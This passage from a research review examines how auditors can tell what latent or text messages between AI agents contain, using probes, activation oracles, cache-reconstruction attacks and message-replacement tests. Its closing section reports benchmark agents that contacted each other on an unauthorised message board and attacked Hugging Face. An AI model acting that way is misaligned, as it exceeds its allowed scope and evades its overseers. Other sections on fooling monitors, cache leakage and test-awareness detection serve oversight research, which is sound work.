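The bound holds for the probe's true average loss, which the auditor has to estimate from a sample. If the auditor tries fifty probes and reports the best score on one test set, part of that score is luck, so the auditor needs to retest the best probe on new messages. The bound also reflects any correlation between the message and the label, whatever its source. If the dock is occupied mostly in the morning, a message that reveals only the time will produce a positive result. The auditor needs to include the time in the baseline to find out whether the message contains any further information about the dock.

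### Probes of messages between language models

In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) probed LatentMAS, the system in which agents pass on their caches and only the last one writes text. They ran a planner, a critic, a refiner and a final judge on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and each agent before the judge took 20 latent steps. They tested whether linear probes could identify a question's domain (physics, chemistry or biology) and its subdomain.

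The probes read the hidden states of the planner, critic and refiner, and also the "realigned" vectors, which are the same states converted so that the model can take them as inputs. The model uses these vectors to compute the cache that it passes on, so the probes tested the message one step before its final form. Yang and colleagues also probed hidden states, but their agents exchanged text.

The scores below are Macro-F1 scores for the planner in Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two main models. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and averages the scores of all classes, counting each class equally. A class's score falls when the probe misses members of that class or wrongly includes others.

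| What the probe received | Domain, first state | Domain, 20 states | Subdomain, first state | Subdomain, 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text agent's hidden states | 88.96 | 94.67 | 43.72 | 62.11 |
| Latent agent's hidden states | 88.95 | 61.76 | 47.12 | 22.58 |
| Latent agent's realigned vectors | 90.71 | 51.73 | 43.86 | 17.51 |
| Zeros only | 21.67 | 21.67 | 6.08 | 6.08 |

At the first state, the probe scored about as well on the latent planner's vectors as on the text planner's. Over 20 states, the text scores rose and the latent scores fell, with a larger loss for subdomains than for domains. Averaged over the three agents in Qwen3-8B, the 20 hidden states kept 59 per cent of the first state's domain signal above the zero baseline, but only 36 per cent of its subdomain signal. The contrast with text was less consistent elsewhere. For the critic in the smaller Qwen3-4B, the text score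 for subdomains also fell, from 30.63 to 22.63, close to the final latent score of 22.93.

The decline shows only that a linear probe, trained on a limited number of questions, had more trouble finding the subdomain among twenty times as many numbers. Yang and colleagues describe it as information loss along the sequence, but the 20-state input joins all the states end to end, so an ideal decoder could ignore the last nineteen and do at least as well as with the first alone. Accuracy usually held up for the text states, whose input grew by the same factor, so something about the later latent states made the task harder. Finding out whether those states had lost the information would require probing each one separately.

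The same study also shows that decodable content need not be useful. With all the agents' instructions but no latent vectors, the Qwen3-8B system averaged 81.64 per cent over seven benchmarks. Adding the vectors lowered the average to 64.20, and removing the conversion step brought it back to 81.47. Yet the probe read the planner's domain best from the first converted vector, at 90.71. A probe is trained to extract information from a vector, whereas the receiving model has to rely on its existing way of processing it.

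Each of these agents receives the question, so a message revealing that the question is about chemistry adds almost nothing for the receiver under the conditional measure of usable information. The LatentLens probes are therefore good evidence of what outsiders could read in the messages, but weak evidence that one agent gave another new information.

### What a single-agent baseline changes

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined a system of four agents that transfer hidden states while working on mathematics, science questions and code. A linear classifier identified the type of task almost perfectly, and the hidden states alone were enough to identify each agent's role with near-perfect accuracy. They also contained information about whether the answer was correct, most strongly in the middle layers.

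The experimenters then looked for the correctness signal in single agents and found it equally present there. The underlying model therefore seems to compute the signal whenever it solves a problem, whether or not other agents are involved. Without this control, the natural interpretation would have been that the agents had checked one another's work and passed on the verdict.

The control changes the explanation of the signal but doesn't remove it from the hidden states. An auditor still has the same reason to worry that a message reveals the sender's confidence. However, the signal no longer supports the claim that the agents jointly built up knowledge of the answer. To support that claim, an auditor would have to show that a message predicts correctness better than a single agent's states do after equal computation on the same questions.

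A probe that predicts an agent's role may be detecting the wording of the agent's instructions, because the instructions state the role and hidden states reflect the text a model has processed. Giving several agents the same role in different words would show whether the probe identifies the role itself.

The analysis also found that the vectors left most of their available space unused and that the agents' states were highly redundant. The first finding fits Liu's warning about raw capacity. The second offers limited reassurance about a system of narrow modules, because agents that all work from the same question have little to add to each other's knowledge, whereas a camera module and a calendar module start with different information.

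### Variables about people and about the system

Most evidence about human-related variables comes from a model's interior. In a talk, Viegas (2024) reported 97 per cent accuracy in reading a user's socioeconomic status from inside a chatbot, and asked whether such a probe reveals "a world model or a word model". If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce", the probe predicts wealth. It may be reading the chatbot's estimate of the user, or it may have learned which words go with money. An auditor can test this with messages that use words associated with wealth but describe a user who is unlikely to be wealthy, such as a chauffeur who drives a Rolls-Royce for an employer.

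*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compresses a model's beliefs about the user into a vector of 128 numbers. Linear probes could read user attributes from this vector with little loss from the compression. Adding a chosen offset to the vector and feeding the result back into the model changed its beliefs about the user, and therefore its answers, while the prompt stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the probes had merely picked up stray word associations. The experiment did not test messages between modules, because the vector stayed inside one model, but a designer could easily send 128 numbers to another module.

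The four-agent analysis recovered agent roles from the states that agents exchange, which is the strongest result for self-related variables in such states. The role-confusion probes use a model's internal states instead and measure something slightly different, which participant in a conversation a passage seems to come from. This matters for permissions, because a system should treat an instruction from its developer differently from the same words in a web page.

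### Do messages contain rules of change?

None of these studies of communication between agents tested for a model of how the world changes. Yang and colleagues declared the subject of a question, and the four-agent analysis covered tasks, roles and correctness. The closest evidence again comes from inside single models.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models sequences from hidden Markov models. These are processes with a hidden state that changes with fixed probabilities and produces a visible symbol at each step. A belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Linear probes recovered belief states from the language models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, peaked between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the process and model. It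 was very low for shuffled or random belief states. Calculating a belief state requires the rules for how the hidden state changes, so this is indirect evidence that the models had inferred something about those rules. A probe trained on one process worked well on similar processes but poorly on dissimilar ones, so the way the models encoded belief states was partly specific to the process.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, probed two models as they edited real software in 22,714 runs on 1,231 tasks. Linear probes predicted whether the current program passed its tests with an AUC of up to 0.83, while probes with shuffled labels scored 0.50. Other probes predicted the program's properties above chance up to about 25 steps ahead.

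Two simpler explanations could account for part of that foresight. First, a program keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run had two edits in 52 steps, so the program 25 steps later was often the same program. Testing only cases with an edit in between would help with this. Second, some tasks are easier than others, and a probe that detects an easy task can predict success without any information about later edits. Silva and colleagues kept each task on one side of the split, which stops a probe from memorising tasks but not from detecting their difficulty. Comparing runs of the same task, as in the agent-failure study, would help here.

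A test of P(s′ | s, a) needs to vary the action, and neither experiment did. To test a message for a rule of change, an auditor could give a probe the message and an action, such as "turn left" or "reverse", and train it to predict the forklift's next position. The baseline would be a second probe given the same action and the true current position. If the first probe predicts better than the second from starting positions absent from training, the message carries information about how the forklift moves as well as where it is.

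### Recovering the original text

A probe can detect only the content that the auditor declared. An auditor can look for other content by reconstructing the text behind an embedding and reading it. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) describes a method that guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the target, and repeatedly revises the guess to bring the two closer. It recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly. The comparison also helps to catch fluent but wrong guesses, because their embeddings will usually differ from the target.

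*Shadow in the Cache* (2025) later extended the concern to caches. It points out that services usually encrypt the traffic between user and server but store caches, and move them between machines, without encryption. Anyone who can read the logs may therefore have the data needed for a reconstruction.

In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested caches that language-model agents passed to one another. Each agent had a private input, such as a user's details or a retrieved document. An adversary with knowledge of the model family trained a decoder to reconstruct that input from the caches. Leakage, as the paper defines it, is usable information with the decoder as the reader.

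With unprotected caches, the attack succeeded at a rate of 0.871 to 0.900 for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B, across two privacy benchmarks and two layouts. This is the most direct evidence that latent messages can expose people's information to unintended readers. A method that limited what agents wrote helped little. In one setting it scored 0.820 for privacy, but the attack still succeeded at a rate of 0.845 because the private input remained in the cache.

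Asif and colleagues also report rates of 0.760 to 0.785 for a LLaMA model, but these need checking. In the LLaMA results for each layout, each of the five methods has the same helpfulness and attack success rates on both benchmarks, to three decimals, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

A message contains more than the input that can be recovered from it. A planner's cache also reflects the results of the planner's computation, which may not appear in the text it received.

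### Models that describe activations in words

An activation oracle lets an auditor ask questions in English about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra weights, trained on about a million examples. Training took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor for an eight-billion-parameter model. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that about 600,000 of the examples trained the oracle to give the words before or after a point in a document, 300,000 to give the target model's instructions, and 60,000 to answer questions.

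The target's vector enters the oracle at a placeholder in the question. If r is the oracle's own hidden state there and h is the vector from the target, the new state is

r′ = r + s‖r‖ · h/‖h‖,

where ‖r‖ is the length of r and s sets the strength, usually 1. The formula uses only the direction of h. If a sender encoded something in the length of its vectors, an oracle of this kind could not detect it, although a probe could.

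Anthropic's summary of this work, *Activation Oracles*, presents the oracles as able to reveal secret knowledge well outside their training data. In the main test, which resembles the party game Taboo, researchers train a model to give hints about a word but never state it, then ask an oracle for the word. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran this test with four oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, and the oracles named the right word in 17 to 65 per cent of cases. That is impressive for a word the model never writes, but an auditor would also get many wrong answers, worded as confidently as the right ones.

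Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't help. In one example, an oracle gave 100 per cent confidence to both a right and a wrong answer about the word "blue". Torrielli and colleagues got better results by asking the same question twenty times and measuring agreement, which gave 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one. If an auditor can list the possible answers, having the oracle score each of them works better still. This raised accuracy for every oracle, and more than doubled it in the best case. However, it requires the auditor to declare the variable, which an oracle was supposed to make unnecessary.

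### False reports from activation oracles

Many answers are too vague to check. When Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle about a model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems, another language model judged 49.4 per cent of the oracle's answers vague or generic. On arithmetic, the oracle was supposed to predict the result before the target model wrote it, but it kept giving the same numbers, including 10 and 12, whether the result was 138 or −8,369.

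The training examples teach an oracle to reconstruct nearby words, so it may reach a correct answer by recovering the text and reasoning from that rather than by reading the answer from the embedding. Jakkli and colleagues designed a test where recovering the text would not help. They gave a model either a complete problem or one with a fact missing, and found 54 short passages, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur in both cases. For 53 of the 54 passages, the oracle gave the same classification whether or not a fact was missing, and it never identified the missing information. It also reported missing information 59 per cent of the time when nothing was missing.

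An oracle can also answer from its own memory. Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics on which Chinese models withhold what they know, and the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the work, recommends a no-activation comparison as a standard check. In an audit, this means asking the oracle the same question with the message removed, since any detail that still appears in its answer did not come from the message.

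In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this account. They found that some oracles output "No" to almost any yes-or-no question, even though the underlying probabilities contain a usable signal. On a test for flattery of the user, one oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. However, Jakkli and colleagues also used AUC and got 0.60 on their own flattery test, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement.

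New training questions, activations from more layers and a stronger injection raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.435 on a benchmark that Bauer and colleagues built, where 0 is chance. They acknowledge that oracles still frequently invent details. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised precision on the secret-word test from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but discarded four answers in five. Training the oracle further on narrow tasks never beat simple linear probes, which suggests that a probe is still the better tool once the auditor knows what to look for.

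An oracle may also have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. A post with the same title reports that an oracle built from a model that hides a word very rarely recovers that word. Building the oracle from the system under audit may therefore reproduce the concealment, so an auditor should start from a copy without the suspect training.

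Researchers have used the same method to check whether a model treats a run as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a procedure in which an oracle receives an activation from one of three depths and the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The experimenters compare the scores for the two answers, then repeat the question with the options reversed in case the oracle favours whichever comes last. This procedure reads activations inside a model rather than messages between modules. The word "test" in a nearby sentence could also produce the same answer, so an auditor would need a comparison in which the surrounding words are identical.

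Two newer approaches train the reader on a different signal. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train a reader to predict the target model's behaviour, so its answers can be checked against what the model does. Bauer and colleagues are more hopeful about natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into words and then try to rebuild the activation from those words. A bad description should make the rebuilding fail, as a bad guess does in text recovery.

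All of these oracle tests used activations from inside a model, and the original training took them from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through its layers. A last-layer hidden state, a cache or the output of a trained link between two models has a different format, so the results may not apply to it. An auditor could train an oracle on the messages and use its answers to choose variables to probe for. If the oracle mentions a user's age, for example, the auditor can collect messages about users of known ages and test whether a probe can predict age from them.

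## Content that the receiving module uses

Probes show what a message contains, but not whether the receiver uses it. Research on emergent communication, in which AI agents learn to signal to one another by trial and error, separates the two. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) define positive signalling as a statistical dependence between an agent's messages and what it observes or does, and positive listening as a change in the receiver's behaviour in response to a message. To detect listening, an experimenter has to change the message and see whether the receiver acts differently.

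### Signalling without listening

Lowe and colleagues produced signalling without listening in a simple game. Two agents each chose an action, and payoff tables set each agent's reward for every pair of actions. The experimenters drew new tables at random each round, and both agents saw all of them. Before acting, each agent sent one symbol to the other. When each agent had two actions, the agents seemed to be announcing their plans, since the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own next action was 0.202.

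The experimenters then trained the agents again, replacing every symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it. The score was 0.198, although no agent had ever received a real signal. This happened because a single network chose both the action and the symbol. Its shared layers sorted situations by the best action, so the symbol varied with the action even if nobody trained the part that produced it. When separate networks chose the action and the symbol, the score fell to 0.028. A hidden state copied from a language model could produce the same effect, because the model computes that state to predict its own next token.

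The receivers ignored the symbols because they already had most of the information they needed from the payoff tables. When Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict the other agent's action, removing the symbol barely reduced accuracy. Decodable content can also fail to help because the receiver can't process it. This may have happened in the LatentLens study, where probes could decode content from the latent vectors but adding the vectors lowered the system's accuracy.

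The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) says that signalling does not guarantee communication. But Lowe and colleagues' formal definition of listening is also easy to satisfy. It compares the receiver's behaviour given a message with its behaviour given a list of zeros, and any difference counts as listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this a relatively weak demand. A receiver that breaks down on unusual input, such as a list of zeros, would meet it.

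The causal influence of communication is a more informative measure. The experimenter holds one round of the game fixed, substitutes each possible symbol in turn, and measures how much the receiver's action probabilities depend on the symbol. In 89.3 per cent of games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of games with eight, the influence was within 2 per cent of its minimum. The round is held fixed because the best response to an announced action can change with the payoff tables. If a receiver always picked the best response, its actions averaged over many rounds would look unrelated to the symbols, even though it used the symbol every time.

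### Replacing the message

An experimenter can try all four symbols in a small game, but a latent message with thousands of numbers has too many possible values to try them all. Message replacement therefore uses a few chosen substitutes, while keeping everything else about the receiver fixed.

| What replaces the true message | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| No message | The total effect of having the channel |
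| Zeros in the same shape | The effect of the content, plus any damage the blank input does |
| Noise with the same average and spread | Whether the receiver depends on the message's structure |
| A message from another example | The effect of having the right message instead of another real one |
| A message the receiver generates itself | What a separate sender contributes |

The fourth comparison is the main test of content. Let Y(m) be 1 if the receiver answers an example correctly after message m, and 0 otherwise. If M is the example's own message and M′ belongs to another example, then

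content effect = average of Y(M) − Y(M′).

In the warehouse, an auditor could give the planner Tuesday's camera message on Wednesday. If the planner does just as well, its success didn't depend on the camera's information about Wednesday.

A message from another example is a better control than zeros because it is the kind of input the receiver normally gets, while zeros may be unlike anything in the receiver's training data. An auditor can shuffle a batch of messages so that no example keeps its own. Both conditions then contain the same messages and only the pairing differs, so unusual inputs can't explain a difference in the results. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, compared the two controls on standard benchmarks. Replacing the message with zeros raised accuracy by as much as 7.5 points or lowered it by as much as 78.1, depending on the model and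 benchmark. Replacing it with another example's message never changed accuracy by more than about 1.5 points.

Replacing a message with one from another example can mislead the receiver, so the content effect may include the harm of wrong content as well as the benefit of right content. Comparing both messages with one irrelevant to the question helps separate the harm from the benefit. Messages from different examples also differ in many ways, so a content effect doesn't show which variable the receiver used. To test a declared variable, the auditor needs pairs of messages that differ only in that variable, such as two from the same scene with the dock occupied in one and free in the other. Replacement also doesn't show who else could read the message. To test that, the auditor needs to compare the intended receiver with an outsider.

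### Opposing effects behind one average

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied message replacement to LatentMAS, the system whose agents pass on their caches. For each question, they ran the final agent with the true message, with no message, with a message it generated itself using the same amount of computation, and with four messages of similar length from other questions. They averaged the results for those four. The total effect of communication then splits exactly into two parts:

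true − none = (other − none) + (true − other).

The first part is the effect of receiving any message of this kind, and the second is the effect of receiving the right one. The table gives both in percentage points for two sizes of the Qwen3 model. GSM8K has school maths problems, ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions, and MATH-500 has competition maths problems.

| Benchmark and model | Questions | Total effect | Any message | The right message |
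|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K, communication lowered the smaller model's score by only 1.00 point in total, because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. Receiving a message lowered the score by 6.17 points, and having the right content raised it by 5.17. The 95 per cent confidence interval for each effect excluded zero. On MATH-500, communication raised the same model's score by 15 points, but more than half of that gain remained when the message came from a different problem.

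These samples are small. With 40 questions, one answer changes the score by 2.5 points, and the MATH-500 results come from one run per model. The interval for the smaller model's content effect on MATH-500 runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, and the larger model's interval includes zero. The experiment shows that a total can hide opposing effects, but the sizes of those effects remain uncertain.

The results for self-generated messages were mixed. On GSM8K, the smaller model did 2.00 points worse with the true message than with its own, though the interval included zero. On MATH-500, the larger model did 10.00 points better with the true message, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. Combined with the table, this implies that the larger model's own message about the right problem didn't help, while a message about a different problem added 8 points. This pattern is hard to explain as communication,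 and it may be chance, since there were only 40 questions. Every agent in LatentMAS is a copy of the same model, so a separate sender differs from the receiver mainly in its role instructions.

Zhang and Emu also measured how much each message changed the receiver's probabilities for the first token of its reply. Some large changes on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge brought no overall gain, and some runs on MATH-500 improved despite small changes. A change in these probabilities therefore shows that a message affects the receiver, but not that its content is helpful.

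### Facts that only the sender knows

The final agent can attempt all of these benchmark questions without help. Cheng and colleagues built a task it could not do alone. For every example, a program invented four facts of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", using random seven-letter strings. The sender received the facts, while the receiver got only a question that named one signal word and asked which of four entities, labelled A to D, kept it. Because the strings were new, no model could have learned the answers in training.

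With the right cache from LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B answered 500 of 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had processed four irrelevant facts instead, the receiver scored 23 to 25 per cent, about chance. The difference was similar for the 4B and 14B versions of Qwen3 and for Microsoft's phi-4. It was smaller for Mistral-Nemo-12B, which scored 84 to 86 per cent with the right cache. The score was again 500 of 500 when the facts were put into short paragraphs of ordinary prose.

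When given another example's cache, Qwen3-8B scored about 11 per cent, well below chance. About 64 per cent of its answers matched the other example's correct letter, compared with 21 to 23 per cent when the cache was irrelevant. The receiver was therefore using the message's content even when it was wrong.

This is strong evidence that private information crossed from one module to another, but its form is less clear. In the experiment's formal description, the cache depends on the question as well as the facts, so the sender may have worked out the answer and passed on "B". The wrong answers suggest something like this, because the other example's facts don't mention the signal word in the receiver's question and so couldn't by themselves lead the receiver to the other example's letter. The receiver must have picked up something about the other question or its answer. To check whether the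 facts themselves cross over, an experimenter could choose the question after the sender has produced its message.

The information may also have come from a copy of the sender's input rather than its latent reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues used a version of LatentMAS that drops the prompt's part of the cache and keeps only the newest latent steps, accuracy fell to about 3.5 per cent with both right and wrong caches. But most of those replies contained no readable answer, so the test doesn't show where the information was.

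In a further condition, the receiver's own prompt contained the correct facts as text. The receiver then answered all 500 questions correctly, whether it received the right cache, an irrelevant one, or one from another example. A wrong cache, which had determined most of its answers when the prompt lacked those facts, now did no measurable harm. A replacement test that finds no effect under normal conditions may therefore find one when conditions change. For example, a planner may ignore the camera's report on the dock while its dock sensor works, then rely on that report entirely when the sensor fails. So the replacement test should also be run with the receiver's other sources switched off.

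### When the receiver can manage alone

Cheng and colleagues wanted to show that the right cache made almost no difference on ordinary benchmarks. A small or noisy experiment can miss a large difference, so failing to detect one isn't enough. An equivalence test uses a margin, set in advance at the smallest effect that would matter in either direction. The test must reject both the possibility that the true effect is at or above the top of the margin and the possibility that it is at or below the bottom. For a single test at the usual 5 per cent level, this means the whole 90 per cent confidence interval must lie inside the margin.

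Cheng and colleagues set the equivalence margin at 2.8 points either way, because LatentMAS's developers had reported an average gain of 2.8 per cent over a version that communicates in text. They ran 500 questions five times in each condition. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, accuracy was 93.68 per cent with both the right cache and another question's cache, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.98 to +0.98. All seven combinations of a Qwen3 model and a benchmark passed the equivalence test. The largest difference, for the 4B model on GSM8K, was a statistically detectable 1.52 points in favour of the right cache. Mistral-Nemo showed no detectable advantage from the right cache, but it did not pass the equivalence test after correction for multiple tests.

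Zhang and Emu, who used a margin of one point, could not answer the same question. None of the intervals they showed for GSM8K and MATH-500 fell within that margin, and only two of Cheng and colleagues' nine intervals would have.

One objection to the wider margin is that it exceeds every gain LatentMAS's developers list for the model and benchmark combinations in the audit, which range from −1.6 to +2.3 points. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the listed gain is 0.3 points and the interval for the right cache runs from −1.34 to +2.14, so the right cache could account for the whole gain. Cheng and colleagues reply that the individual gains are listed without any measure of uncertainty, and that a negative gain can't define a margin. Their result rules out a content effect as large as the headline gain, but not one as small as the individual gains.

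An auditor can also learn little about privacy from a margin on benchmark accuracy. A receiver could take a user's address from a cache and later act on it, even if the cache didn't improve its score on a maths benchmark. To detect this, the auditor needs a test in which the receiver's behaviour depends on the address, and a margin based on the potential harm.

MedQA shows most clearly how zeros can mislead. Qwen3-8B scored 75.2 per cent with the right cache, 74.8 with another question's, 64.2 with none and 60.5 with zeros. An auditor who compared only the right cache with zeros would find an effect of 14.7 points and might conclude that the agents were sharing medical knowledge. The other two conditions split this effect into three parts:

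- 0.4 points came from having the right cache instead of another question's.
- 10.6 points came from having any real cache instead of none.
- 3.7 points were damage done by the zeros themselves.

The middle figure partly reflects the format of the replies. Without a cache, the scoring program could not read an answer in 554 of 2,500 replies, compared with 34 when the right cache was present.

Both audits tested Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Cheng and colleagues' figures imply that the cache lowered accuracy by 1.60 points overall. Having any cache lowered it by 3.12 points, and having the right one raised it by 1.52. Zhang and Emu's two effects have the same signs but are two to three times as large. The audits used different questions and settings, but Cheng and colleagues' larger sample makes 1.52 the better estimate, and the agreement in direction suggests that the opposing effects are real.

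### Three systems under the same test

Cheng and colleagues repeated the invented-facts task with two other systems. KVComm passes on only some layers of the sender's cache, in this case 11 of 36. Cache-to-Cache uses a trained fuser to connect two different models. The receiver was always Qwen3-8B, and the table shows the average percentage of correct answers over three runs.

| System | Right cache | Another example's | Irrelevant facts | Zeros |
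|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 |
| KVComm | 31.6 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23.0 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 6.0 |

KVComm passed on some private information. The right cache beat the alternatives in every run, but its advantage was only about a tenth as large as in LatentMAS. Cheng and colleagues had chosen KVComm's layers using examples of the same task, which should have helped it.

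An experiment with Cache-to-Cache detected no transfer of the sender's facts. Scores were still 17 points higher with the right cache than with zeros, so a test that used only zeros for comparison would have wrongly indicated that the channel delivered those facts. A second experiment, with the facts in prose, gave the same result. One likely reason is that both models process the same input, so the system's fuser may never have had to convey information that only the sender had.

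These results come from one configuration of each system, so they can't be used to rank the three designs. The published evaluation of Cache-to-Cache includes this pair of models only as a single point on a graph. A probe or a different receiver might still have found the facts in Cache-to-Cache's messages.

### Small messages between diffusion models

A whole cache contains so much that it is hard to say which part affected the receiver. Gazzaev and colleagues tested a much smaller message of four vectors, totaling 512 numbers. Their agents were diffusion language models, which begin with a masked answer and revise it over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The researchers left the models unchanged and, for each task, trained an encoder for the sender and an adapter that feeds the message to the receiver.

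One task required the receiver to follow a chain of facts, some of which only the sender had. Accuracy was 8.6 per cent without a message, 72.9 per cent with the right message and 9.3 per cent with a message from another example. The experimenters also changed a single fact in the sender's input while keeping the receiver's text the same. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4 per cent of cases, and in 72.9 per cent it gave the answer that the new fact required. This is close to the ideal test of a declared variable, since the two messages came from situations that differed only in that fact.

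In the second task, one agent knew which of ten slots it needed, and the other had a table giving the code for each slot. The first agent had to send a request, and the second had to reply with the code. Accuracy was 100 per cent with the right messages, 9.8 per cent with no messages and zero with wrong ones. When the agents could exchange messages only once, at the end, accuracy was 10.8 per cent, because the agent with the table did not know which code to look up. An auditor who examined only the last message would see the code but not the request that prompted it, so each exchange needs its own replacement test.

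The third task used science questions that depend on two facts, with one fact given to each agent. The drop from 80.8 to 46.8 per cent reported earlier comes from this task. Without any message, the receiver scored 72.6 per cent, so the right messages raised accuracy by 8.2 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 25.8. About three-quarters of the 34-point content effect was therefore harm from wrong messages. Training had encouraged messages to preserve the answer label, and each wrong message came from a question with a different answer, so the sender may have been passing on its preferred answer instead of its scientific fact. Timing also mattered, since a single exchange just before the final answer raised accuracy to 87.8 per cent, above the score for four exchanges.

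The experimenters trained these channels to carry particular content, so the results are weak evidence about what two ordinary models would exchange without such training. They are more useful for testing an audit method. If a method can't find the requested slot in a channel built to carry it, an auditor shouldn't trust the method when it finds nothing in an unknown channel.

### Facts, rules of change and models of people

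These audits show that one module can change another's answer by sending it facts or task content, which is the simplest kind of world-model content. None tested whether a receiver can acquire a rule for how the world changes.

An earlier experiment, in *Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2020), came closer to testing for world-model content. A listener was placed in a grid where it could see only one square in each direction. A flag lay along one of two paths, and the listener had time to explore only one. A speaker that could see the whole map sent the listener a message. The listener had to turn the message into a prediction of what it would see later, and its controller used that prediction to choose where to go. Success rose above the 50 per cent expected without communication, but dropped sharply when the flag was further away.

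The design addresses a weakness in most tests of listening, which is that a message can change the receiver's behaviour without describing the world, as a command such as "go left" does. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky propose that a listener told about a distant object should act as it would if it could see the object. An auditor can use this as a test by giving the receiver a new goal. A planner that has learned "the left corridor is blocked" can use the fact on any route, whereas "turn right" helps only with the original one. In the experiment, images of the listener's predictions showed whole stretches of the successful path instead of just the flag. The experiment tested a message about the state of the world, not about how the world changes, because only the flag's location changed between games and the method assumes that objects stay where they are.

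*Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026) used a task that required prediction. One agent watched an object fall through a grid, sometimes diagonally and bouncing off the sides. The other moved a catcher along the ground but didn't see where the object would land until it was too late to move. Each agent learned its own world model, and the first sent messages based on its model's internal state. The second agent's typical score was 28.5 in the best version with messages, 5.9 without them, and 38.2 when the agents shared everything they saw.

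The messages clearly helped the catcher anticipate the object, but they may not have contained the rule of motion. The first agent could have predicted the landing column and sent only that, or it could have sent the object's position and left the catcher to work out the rest with its own world model. Takayama and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't analyse what information the messages carried.

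A replacement test could isolate a rule by giving only the sender access to it. Suppose docks stay locked for ten minutes after a delivery in one simulated warehouse and for twenty in another, but the planner sees the same things in both. The auditor swaps the senders' messages and asks the planner when docks will open, including for docks and delivery times that the messages didn't mention. If the planner's predictions follow the swapped rule in those cases, it has received a model of change.

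The evidence on models of people is even thinner. *Mind or Message?* (2026) studied text-based agents with private priorities. When asked what its partner believed about it, an agent gave the partner's stated belief 72.5 per cent of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. The paper's explanation is that both agents drew on their shared conversation and had no independent model of each other's private state. An agent may instead have answered with its own true priority, which matched its answer 68.8 per cent of the time. The difference between 72.5 and 68.8 per cent was too small to distinguish these explanations.

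That experiment measured what agents infer from a conversation, not whether one module can give another a working model of a person. An auditor could test the latter by letting the sender observe how a simulated reviewer responds to many reports, then swapping its message with one about a different reviewer. The receiver would have to predict the reviewer's decisions on reports unlike any the sender had seen. Learning only that the reviewer rejected report 12 would help it little, but if it had learned that the reviewer rarely reads past the first page, it could predict the new decisions and exploit the habit.

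## Content stated in natural-language messages

If the warehouse camera module writes "Dock 3 is occupied" to the planner, an auditor doesn't need a probe to learn what the message contains. This is the main attraction of having modules write to one another in ordinary language. The argument that such a system is open to inspection has three premises:

1. The log contains every message that the modules exchange.
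2. A monitor, meaning a person or model that reads messages and flags some of them, understands each message as the receiver does.
3. Whatever matters to the receiver is in the words.

If all three hold, anyone who reads the log can learn what the modules told one another about the world, people and the system. An incident in July 2026 gave auditors an unusually large log they could use to check whether all three hold.

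### Whether the log is complete

That month OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, intending them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In an investigation led by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes their findings.

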